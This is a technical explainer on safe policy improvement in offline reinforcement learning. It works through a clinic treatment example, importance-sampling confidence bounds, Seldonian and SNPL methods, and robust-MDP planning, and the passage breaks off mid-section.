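# Safe policy improvement: replacing a working policy from its logged data, with a guarantee against doing worse

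## Stating the problem: a working policy, its logs and a promise not to do worse

Safe policy improvement is a problem in offline reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that computes decision rules from recorded data without running new experiments. An organisation already uses a decision rule, its baseline policy, and keeps logs of what the rule did and the results. The task is to compute a new policy from those logs and guarantee, with a probability the organisation chooses, that the new policy performs worse than the baseline by no more than a stated amount.

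*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that did much to define the problem, uses "safe" in a narrow sense. A method is safe if it guarantees with high confidence that every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. The motivating example is a sometimes fatal disease that doctors already treat according to some policy. Records of past patients might point to a better policy, and the doctors must decide when to switch.

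The question is hard because a bad update can stay in force for a long time before anyone notices. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) points out that in clinical tests and crop management, the outcome of a treatment may take years to show. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes the same worry in business, where managers don't usually deploy an untested strategy unless somebody can tell them how it will compare with the current one.

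### A clinic as a Markov decision process

Suppose a clinic treats a chronic disease and sees each patient every six months. At each visit the patient is either stable or in relapse. Stable patients continue as before. For a patient in relapse, the doctor prescribes either tablets or injections.

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S (stable, relapse), a set of actions A (tablets, injections, carry on), a probability of reaching each next state from each state and action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In this example, a stable patient stays stable until the next visit with probability 0.9, and a relapsed patient recovers by the next visit with probability 0.5 on tablets and 0.3 on injections. The clinic doesn't know these probabilities. The reward is 1 for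 every visit at which the patient is stable and 0 otherwise.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Under the clinic's baseline policy, 99 in 100 relapsed patients get tablets and one gets injections. The usual score for comparing policies is performance, the expected sum of rewards from the initial state, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor gamma. With gamma at 0.9, a reward at the next visit is multiplied by 0.9, one at the visit after that by 0.81, and so on. A patient who stayed stable forever would score 10.

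Two equations give the performance of any policy in this clinic. Write V(stable) and V(relapse) for the expected scores from each state, and p for the chance that a relapsed patient recovers under the policy:

V(stable) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(stable) + 0.1 × V(relapse)]

V(relapse) = 0.9 × [p × V(stable) + (1 − p) × V(relapse)]

Patients arrive in relapse, so a policy's performance is V(relapse). Solving the two equations gives 7.02 for the baseline and 5.87 for always injecting.

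The clinic can't do this sum because it has only its logs. Each entry records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The count N(s,a) is the number of times the clinic chose action a in state s. Suppose the logs hold 200 relapse visits. The clinic prescribed tablets at 198 of them, and 99 of those patients recovered. It gave injections at the other two, and both patients recovered. The estimated model, M-hat, is the MDP whose probabilities are these observed frequencies. In M-hat, tablets work with probability 99/198 = 0.5, which happens to be right, and injections work with probability 2/2 = 1.

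### Why optimising in the estimated model fails

The obvious method, deploying the best policy in M-hat, can make results worse. Here that policy gives injections to everyone in relapse. If the logs are accurate about stable patients, it scores 8.26 in M-hat. In the real clinic it scores 5.87, more than a point below the policy it replaced.

At a recovery rate of 30%, the clinic would see two recoveries out of two by chance 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A real system has many estimates based on this little data. With thirty independent ones like this, the chance that at least one looks perfect is about 94%, and an optimiser will tend to pick those because it looks for the highest estimate. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, trace the failure of naive methods to this kind of overestimation. They find that ensuring a naive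 method picks a near-optimal policy may require data that are informative about the value of every policy, including those nobody would want to use.

Petrik and colleagues bound the loss of the M-hat-optimal policy, relative to the best possible policy, by 2 × gamma × R_max / (1 − gamma)² times the largest error in the estimated transition probabilities, where R_max is the largest reward. For the clinic, the multiplier is 180. The estimate for injections puts 0.7 too much probability on recovery and 0.7 too little on relapse, for a total error of 1.4. The bound is therefore 252, which offers little reassurance because returns cannot exceed 10.

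Collecting more logs under the same baseline would do little to improve the estimate for injections. Another 200 relapse visits would make the estimate for tablets more precise but add only about two injections. If a new guideline led doctors to stop injecting, the count would stay at two.

Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in a 2019 experiment on a small grid world with 25 states and four actions. In each of 100,000 runs, they generated a dataset, computed a policy from it and measured that policy's performance. Plain optimisation beat the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were catastrophic, at times even with very large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the logs contained them only once or twice. The way the baseline chose actions mattered more than the amount of data. When the logs came from a policy choosing actions uniformly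 at random, plain optimisation became safe at 100 trajectories.

Theory has since backed up that diagnosis. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, studied the simplest case, a single state with several actions. For any log of 500 entries or more, they proved, there is a problem in which the best action has a share of over 90% in the data and yet picking the action with the best average loses a constant amount in expectation (anything up to 0.3, with rewards between 0 and 1). Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an even barer example. One action has a mean reward of 1 and fills the whole log except for a single entry. The other has a mean of 0 and appears once, and both rewards carry normally distributed noise with variance 1. The average of the good action falls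 below 1 half the time, and the lone reading of the bad one reaches 1 at least 15% of the time, so the naive choice is wrong with probability at least 0.075 however long the log. (That is a loose bound. For a long log the probability settles near 0.16.)

Both results require the bad action's share of the log to keep shrinking as the log grows. At a fixed rate of one injection per 100 relapses, 20,000 relapses would include about 200 injections, which is plenty to show that the action is bad, but a clinic with 200 relapses a year would need a century to record them.

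### The guarantee

What the clinic wants instead is a method whose output meets this condition:

P( performance of the new policy ≥ performance of the baseline − zeta ) ≥ 1 − delta

Both performances are defined in the real environment, not in M-hat. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) states the problem in almost exactly this form, and most of the field uses some version of it.

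The user picks delta, the accepted probability that the promise fails. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, mention 0.05 as a typical value, small enough to make the promise meaningful but large enough that the method can still change the policy. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course, sensibly adds that the promise shouldn't depend on how well anyone has tuned the algorithm's settings.

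The user may also pick zeta, the loss that the guarantee still allows, in the same units as performance. With zeta at 0.2, the clinic accepts a new policy that scores 6.82 against the baseline's 7.02. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that zeta is slack and that improvement is not necessarily achieved. Petrik and colleagues set the slack to zero in their definition of a safe policy. The reason to allow some slack is that a smaller zeta requires more data. In the bound that Laroche and colleagues start from, halving zeta quadruples the number of observations needed for every state-action pair. In practice, researchers often decide how much data to require and then calculate the resulting zeta.

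The baseline is normally the policy that produced the logs, but Thomas instead uses a performance level, which can be the old policy's score or a higher one. The choice matters because the guarantee is only relative to the baseline. If a hospital uses its current practice as the baseline and that practice is poor, a new policy that is just as poor can meet the guarantee.

The guarantee also applies only to the average score. A treatment rule under which 95 patients in 100 score 7.4 and the other five score zero has an average of 7.03, so it passes against the baseline's 7.02 even with zeta at zero. To protect those five patients, the designer has to account for them in the reward or add a separate limit.

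### What the probability is a probability of

The formula leaves open what is random, and there are two answers.

On the frequentist reading, the environment is fixed and the dataset is random. If the clinic could repeat the same years many times, each with a different draw of patients, and run the same method on each set of logs, at most a fraction delta of the runs would produce a policy that breaks the promise. On the Bayesian reading, which Laroche and colleagues use to pose the problem, the dataset is fixed and the environment is uncertain. One updates a prior over possible MDPs on the logs and requires the new policy to keep the promise with posterior probability at least 1 − delta. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) proves the same lemma under both readings.

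This can change the decision. Suppose again that both injections succeeded, and that the recovery rate of 0.5 for tablets is known, zeta is zero and delta is 0.2. A Bayesian who initially considers every recovery rate for injections equally likely now gives an 87.5% probability that injections are better than tablets, which is above the 80% needed to switch. A frequentist checks how often the rule "switch if both injections work" could go wrong. If injections are really just a little worse than tablets, it goes wrong almost 25% of the time, which is more than the 20% allowed. The Bayesian answer also depends on the prior. With a prior equivalent to ten earlier patients on injections, three of whom recovered, the probability is only about 27%, so the Bayesian stays with tablets.

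Specifying a prior is a burden, but Behzadian and colleagues point out that hierarchical priors let evidence from some states inform estimates for others, which helps when the logs cover only a small part of the state space. The frequentist guarantee requires no prior and holds whatever the true environment is, within the method's assumptions, but it applies to the method and not to the particular policy it produces.

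An example from Thomas shows that this guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. Thomas's algorithms may return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. An algorithm that does so 95% of the time and otherwise returns a terrible policy is safe at delta = 0.05, because it proposes a bad policy only 5% of the time. Yet every policy it proposes is bad, so it is wrong to say that a policy from a safe algorithm is good with 95% confidence. An algorithm that never proposes a policy is also perfectly safe under this definition.

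This is why a method can't be judged by its failure rate alone. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports its safe learner's average gain, how often the result is worse than the baseline, and how often it is strictly better. The learner falls back on the baseline wherever it abstains from a decision. Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, where the truth is known, the error rate stayed at or below 0.05. These repetitions test the frequentist guarantee directly, by rerunning the method on fresh datasets and counting the failures.

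There are three main ways to keep the promise. The first is to compute a candidate policy from part of the logs and test it on the rest by importance sampling, which weights each logged trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the candidate to its probability under the baseline. The second is to plan against the worst model in an admissible set, which contains all MDPs within a certain distance of M-hat and is large enough to include the true MDP with high probability. The third, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever N(s,a) is below a threshold N_min and optimises only the remaining probabilities.

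Laroche and colleagues, who invented SPIBB, describe importance sampling bounds as frequentist and their own as Bayesian. The Bayesian label is a bit loose, because SPIBB's guarantee extends a theorem by Petrik and colleagues whose error terms can come from concentration bounds. These are formulas for how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability, and they are frequentist because they describe what happens over repeated datasets. Planning against the worst model can be either frequentist or Bayesian, depending on how one builds the set of models.

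## Testing a candidate policy on held-out trajectories

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned the idea of testing a candidate on held-out logs into an algorithm. The user supplies the logged trajectories (one patient's full history is a trajectory), delta and a required level of performance. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Split the trajectories, with one fifth for choosing a policy and four fifths for testing it.
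2. Use the first part to pick a single candidate policy.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance, meaning a number that the true performance falls below with probability at most delta.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the required level. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the organisation keeps its baseline.

A policy below the required level can pass the test only if the bound in step 3 exceeds its true performance, which happens with probability at most delta. This holds however poor the candidate from step 2 is, so no tuning of the search can break the guarantee.

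Setting the required level at the baseline's performance minus zeta gives the guarantee in its usual form. The baseline's performance is itself an estimate, though. Thomas and colleagues used an empirical average in their experiments, and any error in that average carries over into the guarantee.

### Reweighting old trajectories

Step 3 has to score a policy that nobody has ever run, so it relies on importance sampling. Write b(a|s) for the baseline's probability of taking action a in state s, and c(a|s) for the candidate's. The weight of a trajectory with T decisions is

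w = [c(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [c(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [c(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Multiplying each trajectory's return (its discounted sum of rewards) by its weight and averaging the results gives the estimate of the candidate's performance.

In the clinic example, a candidate might raise the share of injections among relapsed patients from 1% to 10%. Stable visits offer only one action, so they contribute a ratio of 1. A patient who relapsed twice and got tablets both times has a weight of (0.90/0.99)², or 0.83. One who got tablets once and an injection once has a weight of (0.90/0.99) × (0.10/0.01), or 9.1. Such patients are rare in the logs and would be about nine times as common under the candidate, so each one counts about nine times in the estimate.

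The estimate is unbiased. Let P_b and P_c be the probabilities of a trajectory under the working policy and the candidate, and let R be its return. The expected weighted return is the sum over all trajectories of P_b × (P_c / P_b) × R. P_b cancels, leaving the sum of P_c × R, which is the candidate's performance.

The main attraction of the method is that it does not need M-hat, counts, or a finite list of states. P_c and P_b are each a product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio P_c / P_b.

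Importance sampling doesn't need the Markov property either. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery depends on how long the relapse has lasted, which the two-state description leaves out. Any plan computed in M-hat would then rest on a wrong model, but the importance sampling estimate stays unbiased as long as the doctors chose treatments based on what the logs record. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, give this robustness as a main reason to use the method when there is no good model.

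The formula requires the baseline's action probabilities. A recommendation system can log these, but doctors don't record how likely they were to prescribe injections. The clinic would have to estimate that probability, and a wrong estimate biases the weights.

If the baseline never takes some action, the logs contain no trajectories with that action, and the estimate omits whatever return the candidate would earn from them. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, so the omission can only make the estimate too low. The lower bound therefore stays valid, and the likely result is that the baseline stays in place.

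### Three ways to compute the lower bound

The guarantee requires a lower bound on the candidate policy's expected return, which an average of the weighted returns doesn't provide. Weighted returns are hard to bound because most are close to zero and a few are very large. The off-policy evaluation paper shows this on a 20-step version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Over 100,000 trajectories, the weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion.

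That theoretical maximum makes the bounds from textbook inequalities too loose to be useful. The Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality, whose error term grows with the range of the data, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on a quantity that can't be below zero. An empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance, gave −129,703. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest value observed instead of the largest possible, and it gave 0.055.

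Thomas and colleagues got 0.154 by cutting off the tail. They replace every weighted return X above some threshold k by k itself. This can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of the trimmed values is also a lower bound on the candidate's performance. With n trajectories, and Y for the smaller of X and k, the bound is

mean(Y) − 7 × k × ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 × ln(2/delta) × var(Y) / n)

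where var(Y) is the sample variance. A high threshold inflates the middle term, and a low one throws away real return. In the mountain car data the best threshold was around 100, which makes the middle term about 0.009. With a threshold of a billion it would be about 90,000. The threshold must not depend on the data that go into the bound, so the algorithm sets aside a twentieth of the trajectories to choose it.

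This concentration inequality is exact, in that it holds for any number of trajectories and any distribution of returns. It pays for this by being very cautious. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* therefore offers two approximate alternatives:

- Student's t-test subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the average (about 1.65 standard errors for delta = 0.05 and a large sample). It's correct if the average is normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples but can be badly wrong for small samples with long tails.
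- The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement, averages each, and reads the bound off the spread of those averages after correcting for bias and skew. It assumes that resampling the data imitates fresh data well enough.

The paper calls the algorithm "safe" when it uses the exact bound and "semi-safe" when it uses either of the other two. To see how much the distinction matters, the authors drew samples from a skewed distribution with a tail like that of weighted returns, computed a 95% lower bound on its mean, and repeated this 100,000 times at each of several sample sizes between 20 and 2,000. The exact bound was never wrong. The t-test bound was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples and close to 5% of the time in large ones. The bootstrap bound's error rate was around 5% at every sample size, and Thomas found it slightly above 5% in a larger version of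 the test in his dissertation.

The t-test is conservative here partly by luck. A small sample from a distribution like this usually misses the rare huge values, so its average is too low, which is a harmless error for a lower bound. A different distribution may not behave the same way. The paper defends the approximate bounds on the grounds that the model of the environment is also only approximately right, and that its errors may well be larger. That seems fair for web advertising, but the exact bound is easier to defend for a treatment that can kill.

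### Choosing a candidate that can pass

Any offline learning method could produce the candidate, but a method that doesn't account for the test will often produce policies that fail it. Thomas and colleagues use the first fifth of the data to predict the bound that each policy would get in the test, given the number of test trajectories. Among the policies predicted to pass, they choose the one with the highest estimated performance. If they find none, they choose the policy with the highest predicted bound.

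With few trajectories, this search overfits, finding a policy that looks sure to pass but then fails on the held-out data. To counter this, the algorithm stays near the baseline by mixing the two policies, with a share alpha from the new one and 1 − alpha from the baseline. It sets alpha by cross-validation within the first fifth. If alpha is 0.5 and the baseline takes an action 40% of the time, the mixed policy takes it between 20% and 70% of the time.

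### The 2015 experiments

The paper tested the method on three problems, with delta set to 0.05. The simplest was a gridworld of 16 squares, with a penalty of 1 for each step and a limit of 10 steps. The second was mountain car. The third was a digital marketing simulator, which a company had fitted to data from a large firm's website. In the version in the off-policy evaluation paper, 31 numbers describe each visitor, the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times, and the reward is a click. A random policy got a click on about 0.38% of steps.

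On mountain car, a single run of the algorithm with the exact bound never changed the policy when given 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. The t-test needed less data than the exact bound, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions returned an optimal policy.

In other experiments, the algorithm ran repeatedly, deploying each new policy that passed and collecting more data with it. With the bootstrap, this version could certify an improvement after as few as 50 trajectories. It also made better use of the data, because better policies generate more informative trajectories. On mountain car, scored from 0 to 1, the approximate versions reached about 0.6 with 200 trajectories in a single run, and between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number in repeated runs.

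The method was allowed to accept a bad policy up to 5% of the time. It never did so in the gridworld or digital marketing experiments, and did so less than 0.6% of the time in mountain car. The marketing result comes from only 10 repetitions, so it isn't strong evidence by itself. The repeated version reused old test data to choose later candidates, so the formal guarantee covers it only up to the first change of policy. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the paper's error bound for k repeated uses to k × delta.

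In the marketing simulator in Thomas's dissertation, the exact bound certified only part of a new policy's improvement. The baseline's observed click rate was 0.00432. With 100,000 trajectories, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.00447, so the policy would pass. Its true rate in the simulator was 0.004957, about 15% better than the baseline, while the bound certified an improvement of about 3.5%.

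### What a long horizon does to the estimate

The weight is a product with one factor per decision, so the estimate becomes unreliable when trajectories are long. Suppose the baseline picks each of two actions with probability 1/2 and the candidate always picks the first. Over 10 steps, a logged trajectory matches the candidate's choices with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. A matching trajectory gets a weight of 1,024 and every other trajectory gets zero. In a log of 5,000 trajectories, about five would determine the estimate. Over 20 steps, only one trajectory in 1,048,576 matches.

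Guo and colleagues use this case to prove that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In their example, the only reward is a 1 for picking the first action at all H steps, so the candidate's true performance is 1. The variance of the estimate from n trajectories is (2^H − 1)/n. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 requires about 102,000 trajectories for 10 steps and about 105 million for 20.

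Weighted importance sampling, a popular variant, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This adds some bias and lowers the variance, but it doesn't solve the problem. In the same example, the estimate is zero until the first matching trajectory appears and exactly 1 after that. With 1,000 trajectories of 10 steps, there's a 38% chance that none matches. Guo and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories needed can still grow as 2^H.

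These results describe a bad case. The variance depends mainly on the average squared weight, which grows faster the further the candidate departs from the baseline. In the example above, where the candidate always picks the first action, it doubles with each step. If the candidate picks the first action 60% of the time instead, it grows by only 4% a step, reaching 1.5 after 10 steps, 2.2 after 20 and about 50 after 100. This is another reason to mix the candidate with the baseline, since small changes to a policy can be tested over horizons that are far too long for testing a complete overhaul.

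With the exact bound, a long horizon makes the user miss improvements but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Given 200 trajectories of 10 steps, there is an 82% chance that none matches the deterministic candidate. If none does, the estimate is zero and the test rejects the candidate, even if it is perfect. A clinic that sees "No Solution Found" can't tell whether the candidate was bad or there was too little data.

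Guo and colleagues propose shortening the horizon by making decisions less often. An option is a fixed routine that runs for several steps, such as a course of treatment that covers several visits. If both policies choose among the same options and each option lasts at least J steps, the worst-case variance falls from the order of 2^H to the order of 2^(H/J). For 20 steps and five-step options, that means 16 instead of about a million. In a simulated taxi problem with noisy position readings, policies built from options gave errors about ten times smaller than step-by-step policies. However, the logs must come from a baseline that already chose among options. A clinic whose doctors reconsider the treatment at every visit can't regroup its old records into courses.

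### Why choosing and testing on the same data breaks the guarantee

The test needs data that wasn't used to choose the candidate, even though this leaves less data for choosing it. Suppose the algorithm tests two bad policies on the same data and returns whichever one passes. Each has a probability of up to delta of passing by luck, so the chance of returning a bad policy can be as high as 2 × delta. With 20 bad policies whose tests are independent, it could reach 64% at delta = 0.05, and a real search tries thousands of policies.

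In the clinic, a search would pick a policy with more injections because the two patients who got them happened to do well. Testing that policy on the same two patients would seem to confirm the choice, because the test would count the same lucky results again.

The two standard ways to deal with this both make improvements hard to confirm when effects are small and the data noisy. Splitting the data leaves less for choosing a policy and less for testing it, and the policy that looks best in one part often fails in the other. The Bonferroni correction uses all the data but divides delta among the candidate policies, so each must pass a very strict test.

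A third approach, from *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), is to choose policies using the full data but add some randomness to the choice. The idea comes from differential privacy, a field that studies how to publish results without exposing any individual's record. A selection rule is epsilon-stable if replacing one observation changes the probability of any outcome of the selection by a factor of at most e^epsilon. When epsilon is small, the chosen policies depend so weakly on chance features of the dataset that testing them on the same data is almost as good as testing them on fresh data.

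SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) uses all the data to compute a lower bound on each candidate's improvement over the baseline. It adds random noise to each bound and to the threshold of zero, then keeps the first policies that pass, up to a set number. It recomputes the bounds for those policies without noise and returns the policy with the best estimated result among those whose bounds are still above zero. If no policy remains, it returns the baseline.

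The second round has to use a stricter error level, delta′, to make up for the remaining dependence:

delta′ = (delta − x) × exp( −n × epsilon²/2 − epsilon × √(n × ln(2/x)/2) )

Here n is the number of observations, and x can be any number between 0 and delta, chosen to make delta′ as large as possible. Cho and colleagues set epsilon to 0.1/√n, so n drops out. For delta = 0.1, delta′ is about 0.081, a small reduction. SNPL divides delta′ among at most 10 surviving policies, which leaves about 0.008 for each. A Bonferroni correction over the 2,949 policies in their main experiment would leave 0.00003 for each.

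That experiment used data from a randomised trial at a large technology company, which wanted to know which users to text. A policy had to avoid reducing user retention and keep the rise in messaging costs under 50%. The authors resampled about 13,000 observations to create datasets of different sizes and ran each method 300 times. At 12,000 observations, with bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99% of runs. The best alternative did so in 34%; the alternatives included splitting in three different proportions and the Bonferroni correction. None of SNPL's policies broke the limits.

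In the same experiment, splitting the data and using approximate bounds, which hold only for large samples, gave error rates of up to 44% with 500 observations or fewer, well above the 10% allowed. The highest rate occurred when only a quarter of the data was left for the test.

SNPL isn't always the better choice. On synthetic data with clearer effects and 500 candidate policies, it found an improvement in 19% of runs, against 47% for the best split and 63% for Bonferroni. It also doesn't eliminate the need for splitting. Constructing the 2,949 text-message policies used most of the full dataset's approximately 1.2 million observations, which then couldn't be reused for the test.

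More importantly for the clinic, SNPL covers only single decisions, where each user gets one treatment and that treatment doesn't affect who arrives next. Extending it to trajectories looks hard, because the noise has to be proportional to the most that one observation can move a bound. With importance weights, that amount can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Testing for harms other than low performance

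Nothing in the held-out test is specific to reward. A clinic could replace the return by anything it can measure from a patient's record, such as the number of hospital admissions, and compute a bound on that in the same way. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general framework on this observation. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, if it satisfies

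P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − delta

where D is the data, a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns and g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user defines. High confidence policy improvement is the special case in which g is the required level minus the policy's performance. A user can impose several constraints, each with its own delta, and the chance that the result breaks at least one of them is at most the sum of the deltas.

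The framework's main test in reinforcement learning was on the formula that people with type 1 diabetes use to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers used a detailed simulator of human metabolism and required that a new formula not increase the prevalence of low blood sugar. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never broke this rule, and it found improvements with between one and five months of data. A conventional algorithm, which chose the policy with the best importance sampling estimate, often made low blood sugar more common even though its reward function penalised it. The penalty counted low blood sugar against a policy but didn't require evidence that its prevalence wouldn't increase.

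The same approach works outside reinforcement learning. On records of 43,303 Brazilian students, standard methods for predicting university grades from entrance exams overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to *AI Safety*, a UMass Amherst website by the framework's developers. Their algorithms kept the gap within 0.05 points, with approximately 95% confidence.

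The framework protects only against harms that somebody has thought to define, as its authors acknowledge. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also objects that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. This is true of the complete algorithm but less so of the held-out test, which an organisation could run on a policy it bought from a supplier, provided that the supplier never had the test data. However, the test only accepts or rejects the whole policy, so one unsupported change can cause it to reject a candidate with nine good ones.

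Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the same test to fine-tuning language models. They train two scoring models on human preferences, one for how helpful a response is and one for how harmful. They fine-tune the language model to be helpful while keeping an inflated estimate of average harm below a threshold. The fine-tuned model then responds to held-out prompts, the harm model scores the responses, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average score. If the bound is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

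This setting avoids the horizon problem. The researchers don't need importance weights because they can run the candidate on the held-out prompts without exposing anyone to its responses, whereas a clinic can't run a candidate policy without exposing patients to it. The guarantee is also slightly different, since it sets a fixed limit on harm instead of comparing the candidate with the earlier model.

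In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, at delta = 0.1, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. This is limited support, because a method that failed exactly 10% of the time would have no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time. Every candidate also passed the held-out test, so there was no example of the test rejecting a bad model. A second experiment, with Llama 3.2-3B, compared the method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with the same kind of constraint but without the inflated estimate or the final test. Both met the three loosest of five limits on harm, and only the new method met the two strictest, in a single trial of each.

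The extra caution didn't make the model less useful. GPT-4 judged responses to 100 new prompts, preferring the new method's for helpfulness 55% of the time and Safe RLHF's 30% of the time. For harmlessness, it preferred the new method's 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29%.

The guarantee covers the average score from the harm model. The accuracy of that score depends on the quality of the preference data used to train the harm model, and a low average can still include a few very harmful responses. The guarantee also assumes that prompts after deployment come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which is false when users deliberately rephrase harmful requests to get around the language model's training.

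## Planning against the worst model the data allow

Unlike importance sampling, which needs no model of the environment, robust planning uses the estimated model. It puts error bars on the model's probabilities and looks for a policy that performs well in every model within them. This brings back the Markov assumption but avoids the trouble that importance sampling has with long horizons. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) attribute that trouble to importance sampling ignoring the states that different trajectories share. An estimated model makes use of those shared states by pooling the data from all visits to each one.

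### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, started from the fact that a strategy computed from estimated parameters often performs quite differently from what its designer expected. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest performance that one can promise at a chosen confidence level:

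maximise y, over all policies and all numbers y, subject to P( performance of the policy ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − delta

The criterion is Bayesian because the probability is over models, given the logs. It doesn't include a baseline. Laroche and colleagues add one by maximising average performance over the plausible models, among policies that meet the safe policy improvement guarantee.

Delage and Mannor proved that their problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. They also found an approximation. According to the 2016 survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the approximation's error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of times the least-tried state-action pair appears in the data, which is two in the clinic. Behzadian and colleagues use robust MDPs as a more tractable substitute. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities can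 take any value in a given set, and the planner plans for the worst of them.

### Putting error bars on the estimated model

Petrik and colleagues define the admissible set through an error function e(s,a), which limits how far the true probabilities for a pair can be from the observed frequencies. They measure this by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. If M-hat puts a patient's chance of recovery at 0.5 and the truth is 0.4, the chance of relapse is also off by 0.1, so the distance is 0.2. The largest possible distance is 2. A model belongs to the admissible set if, for every state s and action a,

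sum over next states s′ of | P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a) | ≤ e(s,a)

where P̂ stands for the frequencies in M-hat. To choose e(s,a), the paper uses an inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003. For one pair with N(s,a) independent observations and |S| possible next states,

P( L1 distance ≥ x ) ≤ (2^|S| − 2) × exp( −N(s,a) × x² / 2 )

The guarantee needs the error bars to be right for all pairs at once. The union bound, which is also behind the Bonferroni correction, takes care of this by giving each of the |S| × |A| pairs an equal share of delta. Solving for x (after rounding 2^|S| − 2 up to 2^|S|) gives

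e(s,a) = √( (2 / N(s,a)) × ln( |S| × |A| × 2^|S| / delta ) )

With these error bars, the true MDP is in the admissible set with probability at least 1 − delta.

The clinic has two states and three actions, so at delta = 0.05 the logarithm is ln(480), or 6.17. With 198 observations of tablets, e is 0.25 and the true recovery rate is between 0.375 and 0.625. For tablets alone, without the union bound, e would be 0.19. With only two observations of injections, e is 2.48, which exceeds the largest possible distance, so the admissible set allows any recovery rate from 0 to 1. The value of e also grows with the number of states. With 50 states and four actions, 198 observations would give an e of 0.66.

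Admissible sets can be much more cautious than the percentile criterion they stand in for. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with one action and three outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior mean probability of the bad outcome is about 4%. For delta = 0.2, a standard Bayesian procedure gives an L1 set of radius 0.277. The worst model in that set raises the probability to 18%, for a return of 0.025, while the exact return under the percentile criterion is about 0.15. Much of the radius reflects uncertainty about how the probability divides between the two good outcomes, which doesn't affect the return, but in the worst model the whole radius goes toward making the bad outcome more likely.

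### Worst-case performance or worst-case difference

Given an admissible set, Petrik and colleagues compare two objectives. The standard one is to maximise worst-case performance:

maximise over policies: the minimum over admissible M of [ performance of the policy in M ]

This is fairly easy to compute because each state-action pair has its own error bar, so the planner can find the worst probabilities one pair at a time. For each pair, it moves as much probability as e(s,a) allows from the best next state to the worst.

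Suppose for simplicity that the planner knows the relapse rate of the clinic's stable patients. In the worst model, injections never work and tablets work 37.5% of the time, so the planner prescribes tablets to everyone. This avoids the mistake that plain optimisation made in M-hat. The policy's worst-case score is 6.40.

The standard method then treats a new policy as safe only if its worst-case score is above the baseline's best-case score, and otherwise keeps the baseline. In the clinic's best case, tablets work 62.5% of the time and injections always work, so the baseline scores 7.49 and the new policy fails the test. The baseline would also fail if tested against itself, because its worst-case score is 6.37.

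The test is too strict because it evaluates the two policies in different models, and only one model can be true. The alternative objective compares them in the same model:

maximise over policies: the minimum over admissible M of [ performance of the policy in M − performance of the baseline in M ]

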